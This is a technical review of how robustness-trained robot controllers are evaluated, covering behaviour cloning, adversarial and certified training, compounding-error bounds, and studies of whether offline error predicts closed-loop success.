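# Testing the robustness of learned robot controllers on standardised scenarios

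## Learned controllers, robust training and the ways of testing them

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. It is fitted to data, whereas older controllers follow rules written by engineers. Developers usually test a learned controller on recordings first. They feed it camera images from a drive or task that a person performed and measure how far its commands differ from that person's. This check can miss serious failures. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving models and tested them in CARLA, a simulator of towns with traffic and weather. Two of the models predicted recorded steering about equally well, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong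 direction. Their steering curves on the recording looked much alike except for one short, large error in a turn, which barely changes an average over a long drive.

Newer models on real hardware show the same gap. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of controller to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. After training on 200 demonstrations, two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error in predicting the actions in unseen demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11 in the arm's joint units). On the real arm, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its rest pose, a failure that recorded demonstrations cannot contain because the demonstrator always moved the arm.

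Robust training means any method that adds an objective or data meant to maintain performance under disturbance. Both its benefits and its drawbacks may stay hidden until the robot moves, which can make it hard to judge whether the training helps.

### How a controller learns

Most controllers of this kind are trained by behaviour cloning, which is learning from demonstrations. A person drives the car or steers the arm by remote control while a recorder stores the sensor data and the person's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the person's. The idea is old. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN network steered a vehicle along public roads using camera and radar images. With cloning, the developer does not have to define good behaviour numerically, and the robot does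 not have to carry out dangerous experiments. The main weakness is that the expert demonstrates only the situations that arise from competent driving. A controller that drifts towards the kerb soon reaches situations that nobody demonstrated, and its errors can compound from there.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The controller acts, the environment returns a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total, which *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, gives as

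$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a car, the reward might be speed along the road, with a large penalty for a crash. Training exposes the controller to the consequences of its own mistakes, which cloning does not. It requires a great deal of practice, some of it destructive, so developers do much of it in simulation or start from a cloned controller.

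A vision-language-action model is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot data. It writes the resulting policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of a short sequence of future actions $A_t$ given the observation $o_t$, which holds the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into a visual encoder that processes the images, a language backbone that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the motor commands. The web training adds knowledge of objects and words that no robot dataset covers. The robot training is still mostly behaviour cloning, although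 reinforcement learning increasingly follows it. RECAP, one method that uses reinforcement learning this way, more than doubled throughput on the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

### The standard and the adversarial objective

Standard training makes the average error on the data as small as possible. In the notation of Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, it solves

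$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded examples, $x_i$ is the sensor reading in example $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct output, such as the command the expert gave. The controller is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of its adjustable numbers (440,000 in a small driving network, several billion in many vision-language-action models). The loss $\mathcal{L}$ turns the gap between the controller's output and the correct output into a single penalty. For a steering angle, the penalty can be the squared difference. For a vision-language-action model, it is often the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the expert's action.

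Mean absolute error does not depend on how the total error is spread across frames. A controller that is off by 0.2 degrees in each of a hundred frames has the same mean as one that is exact in ninety-nine frames and off by 20 degrees in the last. Squaring the errors penalises the second controller more, but in a long enough recording a single large error has little effect on the mean squared error either.

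Adversarial training keeps the outer average and changes what goes into it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\mu\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \mu),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a change added to the input, $\|\mu\|$ is its size, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. For each example, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change can cause, and training lowers the average of these worst-case losses. The correct output $y_i$ stays the same, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter the right answer. Lechner and colleagues measure size by the largest change to any single number in the input. With $\varepsilon = 2$ on an ordinary image, each colour value may change by at most 2 of its 256 levels, which no human would notice. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula becomes the standard objective.

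Changes this small matter because their effects add up across the whole image. Take a controller that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The worst change moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction does the most harm, so the output shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 160 by 48 pixels, the size used in the driving experiment of Lechner and colleagues, has 23,040 pixel values, and invisible changes to all of them can add up to a wrong turn. The fast gradient sign method, a common way to approximate the inner maximum, applies the same reasoning to a deep network by treating it as linear near the given input. An iterated version takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst change, and deciding whether any harmful change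 exists is an NP-hard problem, which is impractical to solve for networks of ordinary size. The protection from adversarial training has therefore been observed in tests but not proved.

Certified training uses proven limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used a variant called interval bound propagation in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021). It replaces each input number with an interval, say from $x - \varepsilon$ to $x + \varepsilon$, and uses interval arithmetic to calculate, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for any permitted input. Training then lowers the worst loss compatible with those limits. The limits can be much too wide, and the method is hard to scale to large networks. It also certifies only single outputs, so it can prove that the controller never commands "forward" when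 the laser scanner registers an object 20 centimetres ahead, but not that the robot reaches its destination.

Domain randomisation changes the training data but not the objective. Developers randomise the look and layout of the simulated scene for each training episode, then minimise the ordinary average loss (or maximise the expected reward) over all the variations. RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks that Kadam and Parsa cover, varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of the instruction. Because the objective has no inner maximum over these variations, the controller practises on typical draws, with no guarantee of how it will handle a rare bad draw or a kind of variation that nobody thought to include.

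### Scores on recordings, scores on runs

Validation accuracy is the share of correct outputs on recorded examples kept out of training. For continuous commands, such as joint angles, held-out error replaces it. Cowling held out 25 of 225 demonstrations and averaged the absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions over all frames, all six joints and all the steps the arm would execute before planning again.

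Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy counts an example only if the output is correct and stays correct under every change within the budget. Since nobody can try every change, testers run an attack and count the examples that survive it, so a published robust accuracy is an upper estimate: a better attack could only lower it. The two scores can move in opposite directions. In their 2022 paper Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier that recognises an operator's hand gestures for a mobile robot. With standard training it reached 93.5% on newly collected, unaltered images, and 2.3% on validation images under attack with a budget of 8. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 4$ changed the figures to 68.6% and 77.0%. (On one and the same set of images robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy; these figures come from two sets.)

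All of these are open-loop scores, meaning that the tester compares the controller's outputs with a recording, and those outputs do not affect the next image. In a closed loop, the controller's commands move the robot and so change what its sensors deliver next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes the two by the situations they score: open-loop tests use those the expert encountered, while closed-loop tests use those the controller's own actions produce. An open-loop score can also penalise a good alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed on the right. Open-loop testing remains popular because it needs few resources and is exactly repeatable, but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to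 recover.

A rollout is one closed-loop run from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. Cowling's rollouts began from a rest pose with the ball at one of ten marked placements and lasted at most 30 seconds. Each received one label, such as "success", "never started" or "grip failed". The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the stated criterion.

A standardised scenario is a test situation in which the testers fix the layout, starting state, conditions and success criterion in advance and keep them the same for every controller. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark that runs in CARLA and has 220 set routes, each built around one unusual situation. A scenario is called nominal when it is run under ordinary conditions and perturbed when the testers deliberately disturb or change it.

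A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and different seeds give different controllers from the same recipe. Cowling trained SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations with four seeds, and the resulting controllers got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their held-out errors differed by about 1%. Training only the best or the worst of these seeds would have given a different picture of the method, so seeds matter when comparing methods.

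### Four things called robustness

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a controller can have one without the others.

Adversarial and certified training aim for robustness to worst-case input changes, and robust accuracy measures it. These changes are tiny, and someone has to compute them to find the most harmful pattern of pixels, whereas changes caused by weather are not selected for the harm they do.

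Natural changes such as dusk, rain or a shifted camera can alter an image far beyond any usual perturbation limit, but they are not chosen to do harm. Lechner and colleagues trained their driving controllers on summer and winter roads, then tested them on those conditions as well as on autumn and night roads. In the 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues, a model trained on recordings from a single camera completed 84% of its trials in its training town, and 4% in a new town in soft rain at sunset.

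A physical disturbance acts on the robot's body or surroundings, such as a shove, a gust or a heavier load than usual. It may leave the robot somewhere other than where its last command should have put it, even if the camera works perfectly. Developers can prepare a controller for this during data collection. Tampuu and colleagues describe adding noise to the steering so that the car drifts off course and the human driver corrects it, with only the correction used as a training example. Measuring the result requires closed-loop testing, because a shove cannot change the robot's course in a finished recording.

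The last kind of robustness is to new tasks or objects, which many researchers prefer to call generalisation. It is the main selling point of vision-language-action models, and π0.5 has demonstrated it by cleaning homes that were absent from its training data. But it does not guarantee the other three kinds. Kadam and Parsa review models with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail after small changes to a familiar scene.

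### What a full comparison has to fill in

Comparing several training methods under several definitions of robustness requires a result for each combination of method and definition. The 2022 paper by Lechner and colleagues is a useful example because it covers 456 trained models and three tasks: recognising gestures, driving in simulation, and steering a mobile robot using a laser scanner. Each entry below names the task its result came from.

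| Training method | Recordings, unaltered | Recordings, worst change within a limit | Closed loop, nominal | Closed loop, changed conditions | Closed loop, physical disturbance | Closed loop, new task or object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | gestures, laser | gestures | driving | driving | – | – |
| Adversarial | gestures | gestures | driving | driving | – | – |
| Certified | laser | laser (by proof) | – | – | – | – |
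| Domain randomisation | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Fourteen of the 24 cells are empty, and no single task covers a whole row. The results on attacked images come from the gesture classifier and the crash results from a different network, so readers cannot use the table to work out how much robust accuracy they would have to give up for a given amount of safe driving. An earlier study by the same group, which used a physical robot in seven fixed scenarios, adds some closed-loop results for certified training.

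Each closed-loop cell needs a success rate measured on the same standardised scenarios over several seeds. The rows then show how much a disturbance lowers success, and the columns show the effect of the training method. Both comparisons are necessary because a controller that falls from 40% to 35% under disturbance loses less than one that falls from 95% to 80%, but still performs worse in both conditions. Readers can't see both facts in a report that gives only the drop or only the success rates under disturbance.

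The cells are empty because filling them takes so much work. Testing four methods under four closed-loop conditions, with five seeds and ten starting positions, requires 800 rollouts for a single task. Cowling points out that each rollout on a real robot takes minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand.

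## Theory: how a small average error becomes a failed run

The 800 rollouts are needed because a low average error on recordings doesn't guarantee good runs. The average doesn't show when the errors occur, and a moving robot carries the effect of each error into its next decision.

### When the errors come

TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, an article about the 2021 paper by Lechner and colleagues, describes two networks that are each wrong 5% of the time, one sporadically and the other several times in a row. Suppose both make ten decisions a second. If the errors are independent, the chance that five given successive decisions are all wrong is $0.05^5$, about 3 in 10 million, and a run of five occurs on average once in 94 hours. If the errors come in bursts of ten, a 5% error rate means one burst, and so a run of at least five, every 20 seconds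 on average. If the robot travels at half a metre a second, one wrong "forward" decision moves it 5 centimetres and a burst of ten moves it 50.

Both networks have a validation accuracy of 95%. Bursts of errors are probably more realistic, since successive camera frames are nearly identical and a network that misclassifies one will tend to misclassify the next. Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad each mistake is. In the article, Lechner gives the example of a network that classifies a truck as a car or as a pedestrian. Either mistake counts as one error, but the robot may react very differently to a pedestrian than to a car.

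### What feedback does to an error

The simplest model of a closed loop has one number in it. Let $x_t$ be the robot's distance from its intended path at step $t$, starting from zero, and let the controller add an error $e$ at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e, \qquad x_T = e\,\frac{a^T - 1}{a - 1} \quad (a \neq 1).$$

The multiplier $a$ is what the robot and its controller together do to a deviation that already exists. At $a = 0.9$ they remove a tenth of it per step, and at $a = 1.1$ they add a tenth. Here is the size of the deviation after 50 steps, for an error that always pushes the same way and for one of equal size that changes direction at every step:

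| Multiplier $a$ | Constant error | Alternating error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9e | 0.5e |
| 1.0 | 50e | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1,164e | 55e |

The mean absolute error is $e$ in all six cases. At $a = 0.9$ the deviation stays below $10e$ however long the run lasts, while at $a = 1.1$ it grows without limit.

Held-out error is a poor measure of $a$. Suppose the vehicle alone multiplies a deviation by 1.2, and the controller steers back by $k$ times the deviation, so that $a = 1.2 - k$. A controller with $k = 0.3$ is safe because $a = 0.9$ and deviations shrink, but with $k = 0.1$, $a = 1.1$ and they grow. A good driver stays close to the path, and at a deviation of 0.01 the two controllers' commands differ by only 0.002. Their held-out errors will therefore be nearly the same unless the recording includes larger deviations.

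### The horizon-squared bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result on behaviour cloning: the extra cost of a cloned controller can grow with the square of the length of the task. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) writes the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, so lower is better. $\pi$ is the cloned controller, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a mistake per step in the situations the expert visits. The cost of each step is at most 1.

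Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University give a short derivation. If each mistake affected only its own step, a run would contain about $\epsilon T$ of them. Now suppose that the first mistake takes the robot somewhere the expert never went, and that everything after it goes wrong. A mistake at the first step then spoils $T$ steps, one at the second step spoils $T-1$, and so on. Weighting each by $\epsilon$ gives a total of $\epsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$. For a one-minute run at ten decisions a second, with one mistake per thousand decisions, the expected loss rises from 0.6 steps to about 180 out of 600. The bound itself, $T^2\epsilon$, is about twice as large.

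The quadratic growth is a worst case, but it does occur. *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017), a set of course notes, demonstrates it with a contrived game. In each round the player presses one of two buttons, and the correct one depends on a picture and on the previous round's correct button. If a learner applies the correct rule but uses its own last press in place of the previous correct button, a single mistake makes it press the wrong button in every later round until a second mistake corrects it. Most robots recover more easily. A car with $a = 0.9$ recovers from a bad steering command within a few dozen steps, and the bound does not account for this recovery.

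An expert who stays available during training can remove the problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents DAgger, a method in which the controller acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct commands, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. In the limit, this yields a controller whose error is small in the situations it reaches itself, provided the class of controllers contains one that can do the task. The expert must remain available for a number of rounds that grows with the length of the task.

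### Exponential growth with continuous commands

The classical bound treats each command as either right or wrong. This works for buttons but not for steering angles, because a network almost never reproduces an angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this with a simple class of functions whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can reduce the average error to about $1/n$, but the expected share of exactly correct outputs is still zero. The error rate $\epsilon$ is therefore 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Rounding the commands to a grid makes $\epsilon$ usable again, but the rounding errors can then compound.

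With distance in place of right and wrong, the worst case is much worse than quadratic. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of control problems that look harmless. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. For this family they proved that some learner has an error of at most $C_1\epsilon_n$ on the expert's own data, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows. They also proved that for every learner that outputs a simple controller, at least one problem in the family leads to an execution error of at least

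$$C_2 \min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the controller may be. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200 steps, which take four seconds on an arm that receives 50 commands a second. The second term caps the growth.

The proof rests on two systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. Both have two directions of motion, and the expert's data cover only one of them. A controller that copies the expert along that direction still has to respond somehow to a deviation in the other, say by steering back $k$ times its size. With one permitted choice of constants, system 1 then multiplies the sideways deviation by $1.5 - k$ and system 2 by $-0.875 - k$. Deviations shrink only if the multiplier lies between $-1$ and 1. System 1 therefore needs a $k$ between 0.5 and 2.5, and system 2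 needs one between $-1.875$ and 0.125. No value satisfies both. The best compromise, $k = 0.3125$, gives a multiplier of about 1.19 in size either way, and 50 steps enlarge the deviation some 5,400 times. Each expert knows which system it is in and chooses well. The learner has no way to find out, because the demonstrations never leave the line. (Both systems would settle if the controller did nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert.)

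This too is a worst case, and it depends on several conditions. The learner does not know the dynamics and cannot practise. Its controller is smooth and depends only on the current state, apart from any random noise, which must be the same in every state. Lifting the restrictions on the controller makes it possible to avoid this particular construction. For systems that are unstable without control, however, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a bound of $2^H$ that holds for any controller or algorithm, in spaces of high enough dimension and again up to a cap. At that rate, an error of one millionth would reach the cap's order of magnitude in 20 steps.

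They also proved that if the learned controller and the robot together form a stable loop, the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The constant contains the factor $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of a disturbance left after each step. At $\rho = 0.9$ that factor is 10, as in the scalar example. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path also help, because they show the learner what to do away from that path. The bound then grows only in proportion to the horizon. However, a developer who doesn't know the dynamics cannot tell from a recording whether the learned loop will be stable.

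In a simulated version of their construction, Simchowitz and colleagues found that rollout cost rose during a training run while validation loss fell. Random commands did better than every trained controller they tried, because the system settles on its own and random pushes do not build on each other.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two common practices prevent the exponential growth. In action chunking, the controller predicts a sequence of commands and executes several before taking a new observation. If the system is stable without feedback, a sufficiently long chunk lets deviations fade before the controller can react to them badly. If it isn't, the growth can be prevented by adding noise to the commands during the demonstrations, as in the driving practice that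 Tampuu and colleagues describe. A fixed amount of noise is enough, and there is no need to call the expert back as DAgger does.

It is less clear whether this is why chunking works on real robots. For *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Controllers that issued one command at a time, based on an observation from several steps earlier, succeeded as often as chunking controllers. Part of the benefit came from less compounding of errors, and part from the human demonstrators, whose actions were easiest to predict from camera images recorded ten steps earlier. On some other tasks the delay was not enough to match chunking, and Lazzati and colleagues found that a chunking controller also benefits from acting like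 an ensemble of several delayed controllers.

### Low-level gains set the multiplier

Most learned controllers for robot arms do not command the motors directly. They output target joint positions, and a fast conventional loop, the PD (proportional-derivative) loop, converts each target into a torque:

$$\text{torque} = K_p \times (\text{target} - \text{position}) - K_d \times \text{speed} + \text{gravity compensation}.$$

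The gain $K_p$ acts as a stiffness, like a spring pulling the joint towards the target, and $K_d$ acts as damping that resists motion. Engineers set both gains, often without reporting the values.

These gains decide how much of an error in the target reaches the arm. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, worked this out for a single joint that receives random errors of intensity $\sigma^2$. The variance of its position settles at

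$$\frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance and doubling the damping halves it. A joint with a quarter of the stiffness can therefore tolerate four times the mean squared prediction error for the same unsteadiness. For a whole arm with $n$ joints, Seo bounded the probability that the position strays further than $r$ from the expert's within $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 2n(T+1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2n\,\Gamma\,(\hat L + \varepsilon_{\text{gen}})}\right).$$

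$\hat L$ is the validation loss, $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ is an allowance for how much worse the loss may be in a rollout, and $\Gamma$ is the amplification that the gains produce. The bound depends on the loss only through its product with $\Gamma$, so a controller with a loss of 2 and an amplification of 1 has a better bound than one with a loss of 1 and an amplification of 4.

Seo's analysis treats the arm as linear near the expert's path and the errors as independent with mean zero. These assumptions about the errors exclude bursts and steady bias, which do the most damage in the examples above, unless one increases the error term to cover them. The result is also an upper limit on how often the arm fails, so a smaller limit for one arm does not prove that it fails less often than another.

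Experiments have to settle that, and the ones that prompted Seo's analysis are consistent with it. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) varied the gains over a wide grid in six simulated manipulation tasks. To separate the effect of the gains from differences between demonstrations, they recorded each motion once as torques and calculated which targets would have produced it under each pair of gains. The datasets therefore contain almost the same states and differ only in the commands. Low stiffness with high damping gave a higher validation loss than stiff settings but also a higher success rate, and this advantage in success was statistically significant in all six tasks.

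To check the explanation, Bronars and colleagues replayed fixed command sequences with random noise as large as the typical validation loss. The arm usually still completed its task with low stiffness and high damping, but failed completely when it was stiff. They then collected 100 demonstrations on a real arm at each of four extreme settings of stiffness and damping, and trained a controller on each set. Low stiffness and high damping again gave the highest success rate.

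Some of the higher loss may arise because a soft spring needs a more distant target to produce the same torque, which makes both the predicted numbers and their errors larger. Whatever the cause, validation losses from robots with different gains are not comparable. Bronars and colleagues examined several large public datasets and found signs of stiff gains throughout, the setting in which a low loss is least informative.

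### Neighbouring checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied how much the choice of checkpoint matters. To make cloning as easy as they could, they used a simulated two-legged walker with no randomness in its physics, a neural network expert of a type the learner could represent, and 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts varied widely, even between checkpoints one update apart. When they moved the weights of a good checkpoint slightly in two directions, the loss changed almost linearly while the reward jumped up and down.

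The scalar model shows how this can happen. Over 1,000 steps, a constant error $e$ leads to a deviation of about $100e$ at $a = 0.99$ and about 2.1 million times $e$ at $a = 1.01$. If one update moves $a$ from just below 1 to just above it, the loss hardly changes but the walker falls over. Block and colleagues proved a version of this for a constructed linear system, in which some tiny changes to the expert's policy reduce the reward by an amount that grows exponentially with the horizon. This is again a worst case, since other small changes to the same policy do no harm.

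The study tested 278 modifications of the training. Larger networks, other architectures, stronger regularisation and an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations did not remove the swings. Much smaller learning rates and much larger batches reduced them but required far more computation. Keeping a running average of the weights during training and using it as the controller reduced the swings in every setup, with little extra computation. Some other simulated bodies, including a humanoid, had milder swings to begin with.

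Those results came from simulated walkers in 2023, but Cowling's SmolVLA seeds had nearly equal held-out error and performed very differently on the arm, which suggests that current models have a similar problem. If a developer compares standard with robust training by testing one checkpoint of each, chosen by validation loss, the difference in success may come from where training happened to stop.

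### Three error types and a theorem about robust training

Everything so far applies to any cloned controller. Lechner and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, tried to derive what robust training in particular does to the pattern of errors. They distinguish three types, using a threshold $\eta$ above which a loss counts as an error:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$, while all other inputs within a small distance of it have a loss below $\eta$.
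- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input.
- A conditional error is a region of inputs whose average loss is above $\eta$, while the average over all remaining inputs is below $\eta$.

The distances are between sensor readings, not moments in time. Still, a moving robot usually leaves a transient error behind at the next reading, while a conditional error lasts as long as the robot stays in the region. This is one way a modest error rate turns into bursts of errors.

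Their method, safety-domain training, adds protected regions to the standard objective. Each region is a set of inputs with a prescribed output, such as the laser scans that must never lead to "forward". Training minimises

$$L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{regions}}$$

until the largest loss anywhere in the protected regions is at most $\delta$. The data term $L_{\text{data}}$ is the standard objective. The second term, $L_{\text{regions}}$, takes the largest loss in each region and averages these worst cases over all regions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the regions count against the ordinary data. Theorem 1 is the inequality

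$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L \mid x \text{ inside the regions}] \;\le\; \mathbb E[\mathcal L \mid x \text{ outside them}].$$

The proof takes two steps. Inside the regions, no loss exceeds $\delta$, so the average loss there is at most $\delta$. Lechner and colleagues assume that, outside the regions, the expected loss is at least as large as the training loss, and the training loss is at least $\delta$. The average loss outside is therefore at least as large as the average inside.

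The second step has a gap. The proof assumes that the total training loss, with both terms of the objective, is at least $\delta$, but it needs the data term alone to be at least $\delta$. For example, if $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the loss is 0.08 everywhere inside the regions and 0.05 everywhere outside, the total is 0.13. The assumption then holds, but the loss is higher inside. Assuming that the data term itself is at least $\delta$ would close the gap, but it would also mean assuming half of the conclusion.

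The proof is even weaker for ordinary adversarial training, which Lechner and colleagues treat as the special case where the protected regions are small neighbourhoods of the training examples and the set of plain examples is empty. The data term then vanishes, which leaves the second step of the proof without justification.

Even with these repairs, the theorem only compares one network's average loss inside the regions with its average loss outside them. Suppose standard training gives a loss of 0.05 everywhere, and safety-domain training lowers it to 0.01 inside the regions and 0.02 outside. The inequality holds, although the robust network is better everywhere. The inequality also does not guarantee a conditional error as defined, because the two averages may be equal or lie on the same side of $\eta$.

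To compare robust training with standard training, Lechner and colleagues add two assumptions. Locality means that the network's performance on one input does not depend on its performance on inputs further than some distance $K$ away. Training stability means that retraining gives about the same expected loss on every sample. If both hold, the network should perform equally well under either kind of training on inputs far from all protected regions, so any extra error must lie near a region. (The printed condition has the inequality reversed, which puts the extra errors at a distance of at least $K$.) They also cite Theorem 1 to conclude that the extra errors lie outside the regions, but that theorem is about one network and cannot support a comparison between two. The robust network may also be worse than the standard one inside a region, as long as its loss there stays below $\delta$.

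Either assumption could fail. All inputs share the same weights, so a change made for one region can alter outputs far away. The paper also gives no value for $K$, which is needed to determine how close counts as "near". Training stability is plausible for the average loss, which Block and colleagues found to be smooth, but the argument requires it for each individual sample.

The inference from conditional errors to the other types is weaker still. Lechner and colleagues argue that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional errors, and infer that adversarial training can cause them too. But a method that tends to produce conditional errors need not produce every special case of them. Also, a systematic error does not meet the definition of a conditional error, because it leaves no remaining inputs with a low average loss.

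Lechner himself called the theory "limited" in his comments to TechTalks, and read it as saying that adversarial training changes the weight of different parts of the data. That reading is reasonable, because a network with finite capacity that must do very well on some inputs may do worse on others. The three types are also useful labels for failures on a real robot, and the same paper reports robot tests with examples of transient and conditional ones. But the theorem concerns loss, and the outcome of a rollout also depends on the route. If extra errors collect along the edge of a protected region, a robot that crosses the edge once may lose a few centimetres, while one that follows it for several seconds may never reach its goal.

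## Correlation studies: does error on recorded data predict success?

Most of the theory covers worst cases, so developers can't use it to estimate how often a controller with low held-out error performs badly in practice. To measure this, researchers compute the error of several controllers on recorded data, run the same controllers, and calculate how strongly error correlates with success.

Correlation studies usually measure the relationship between error on recorded data and success with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely error and success follow a straight line, while a rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the controllers' order by error with their order by success. If lower error always went with higher success, the rank correlation would be −1. If the two orders were unrelated, it would be about 0.

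The correlation depends heavily on which controllers are compared. Almost any score can separate very bad controllers from good ones, but developers usually have to choose among several that all work fairly well.

### What the recordings contain

For this reason, Codevilla and colleagues calculated their main correlations in 2018 using only the half of their driving models with the better offline scores. They had tested all 45 models at up to eleven stages of training, with 25 trips per test, in a town and weather that were absent from the training data. The correlation between squared steering error and success rate was 0.39 (they omitted the minus sign), which means that a straight line accounts for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared).

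That figure came from recordings of ordinary driving with one forward-facing camera. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation recordings included driving with noise added to the steering, and to 0.77 when they came from three cameras, two of them turned 30 degrees to the side. A side camera shows the road roughly as the front camera would if the car were pointing off course. Its images therefore test how the network responds to deviations, which images from the expert's own path barely test.

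Changing the error formula helped less. On the single-camera recordings, mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, and counting how often the network confused left, straight and right raised this to 0.65. The thresholded relative error, which is the share of frames in which the steering error exceeds a set fraction of the correct angle, gave 0.64. Adding up errors over successive frames, which should catch the most damaging bursts, brought no improvement. Some disagreement between recorded-data error and closed-loop scores is unavoidable, because closed-loop scores do not fully agree with each other either. The distance driven between infractions and the share of the route completed had a correlation of only 0.44.

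Codevilla and colleagues also simulated a developer's choices by testing the options for six design decisions, such as network depth or the amount of training data, in two towns. The option with the lowest squared error also drove best in 6 of the 12 cases. Picking at random would have been right in almost five, since some decisions had only two options and ties counted as correct. The option with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10 cases. With the threshold at 10% of the correct angle, even the best models' errors exceeded it in 89% of frames, so small differences in the remaining frames decided the ranking.

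One of these decisions involved a simple form of robust training. Two models differed only in their training images, which for one of them included blur, noise, changed brightness and blanked-out patches:

| Test town | Squared error, plain images | Squared error, altered images | Trips completed, plain images | Trips completed, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 19 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
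| New town | 0.0166 | 0.0051 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

A developer with recordings from the training town alone would have rejected the better driver, because its error there was almost twice as high. Recordings from the new town would have led to the right choice. (The difference of three trips in the training town could be chance, but the difference of eight in the new town probably isn't.)

Easy frames can also hide large differences between networks. Codevilla and colleagues scored three existing networks on predicting, from dashboard videos of real driving, whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78% to 83%, but accuracy in turns ranged from 32% to 51%. The study did not include driving a car with these networks, so it is unknown which figure would have predicted success better.

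### Loss and action error

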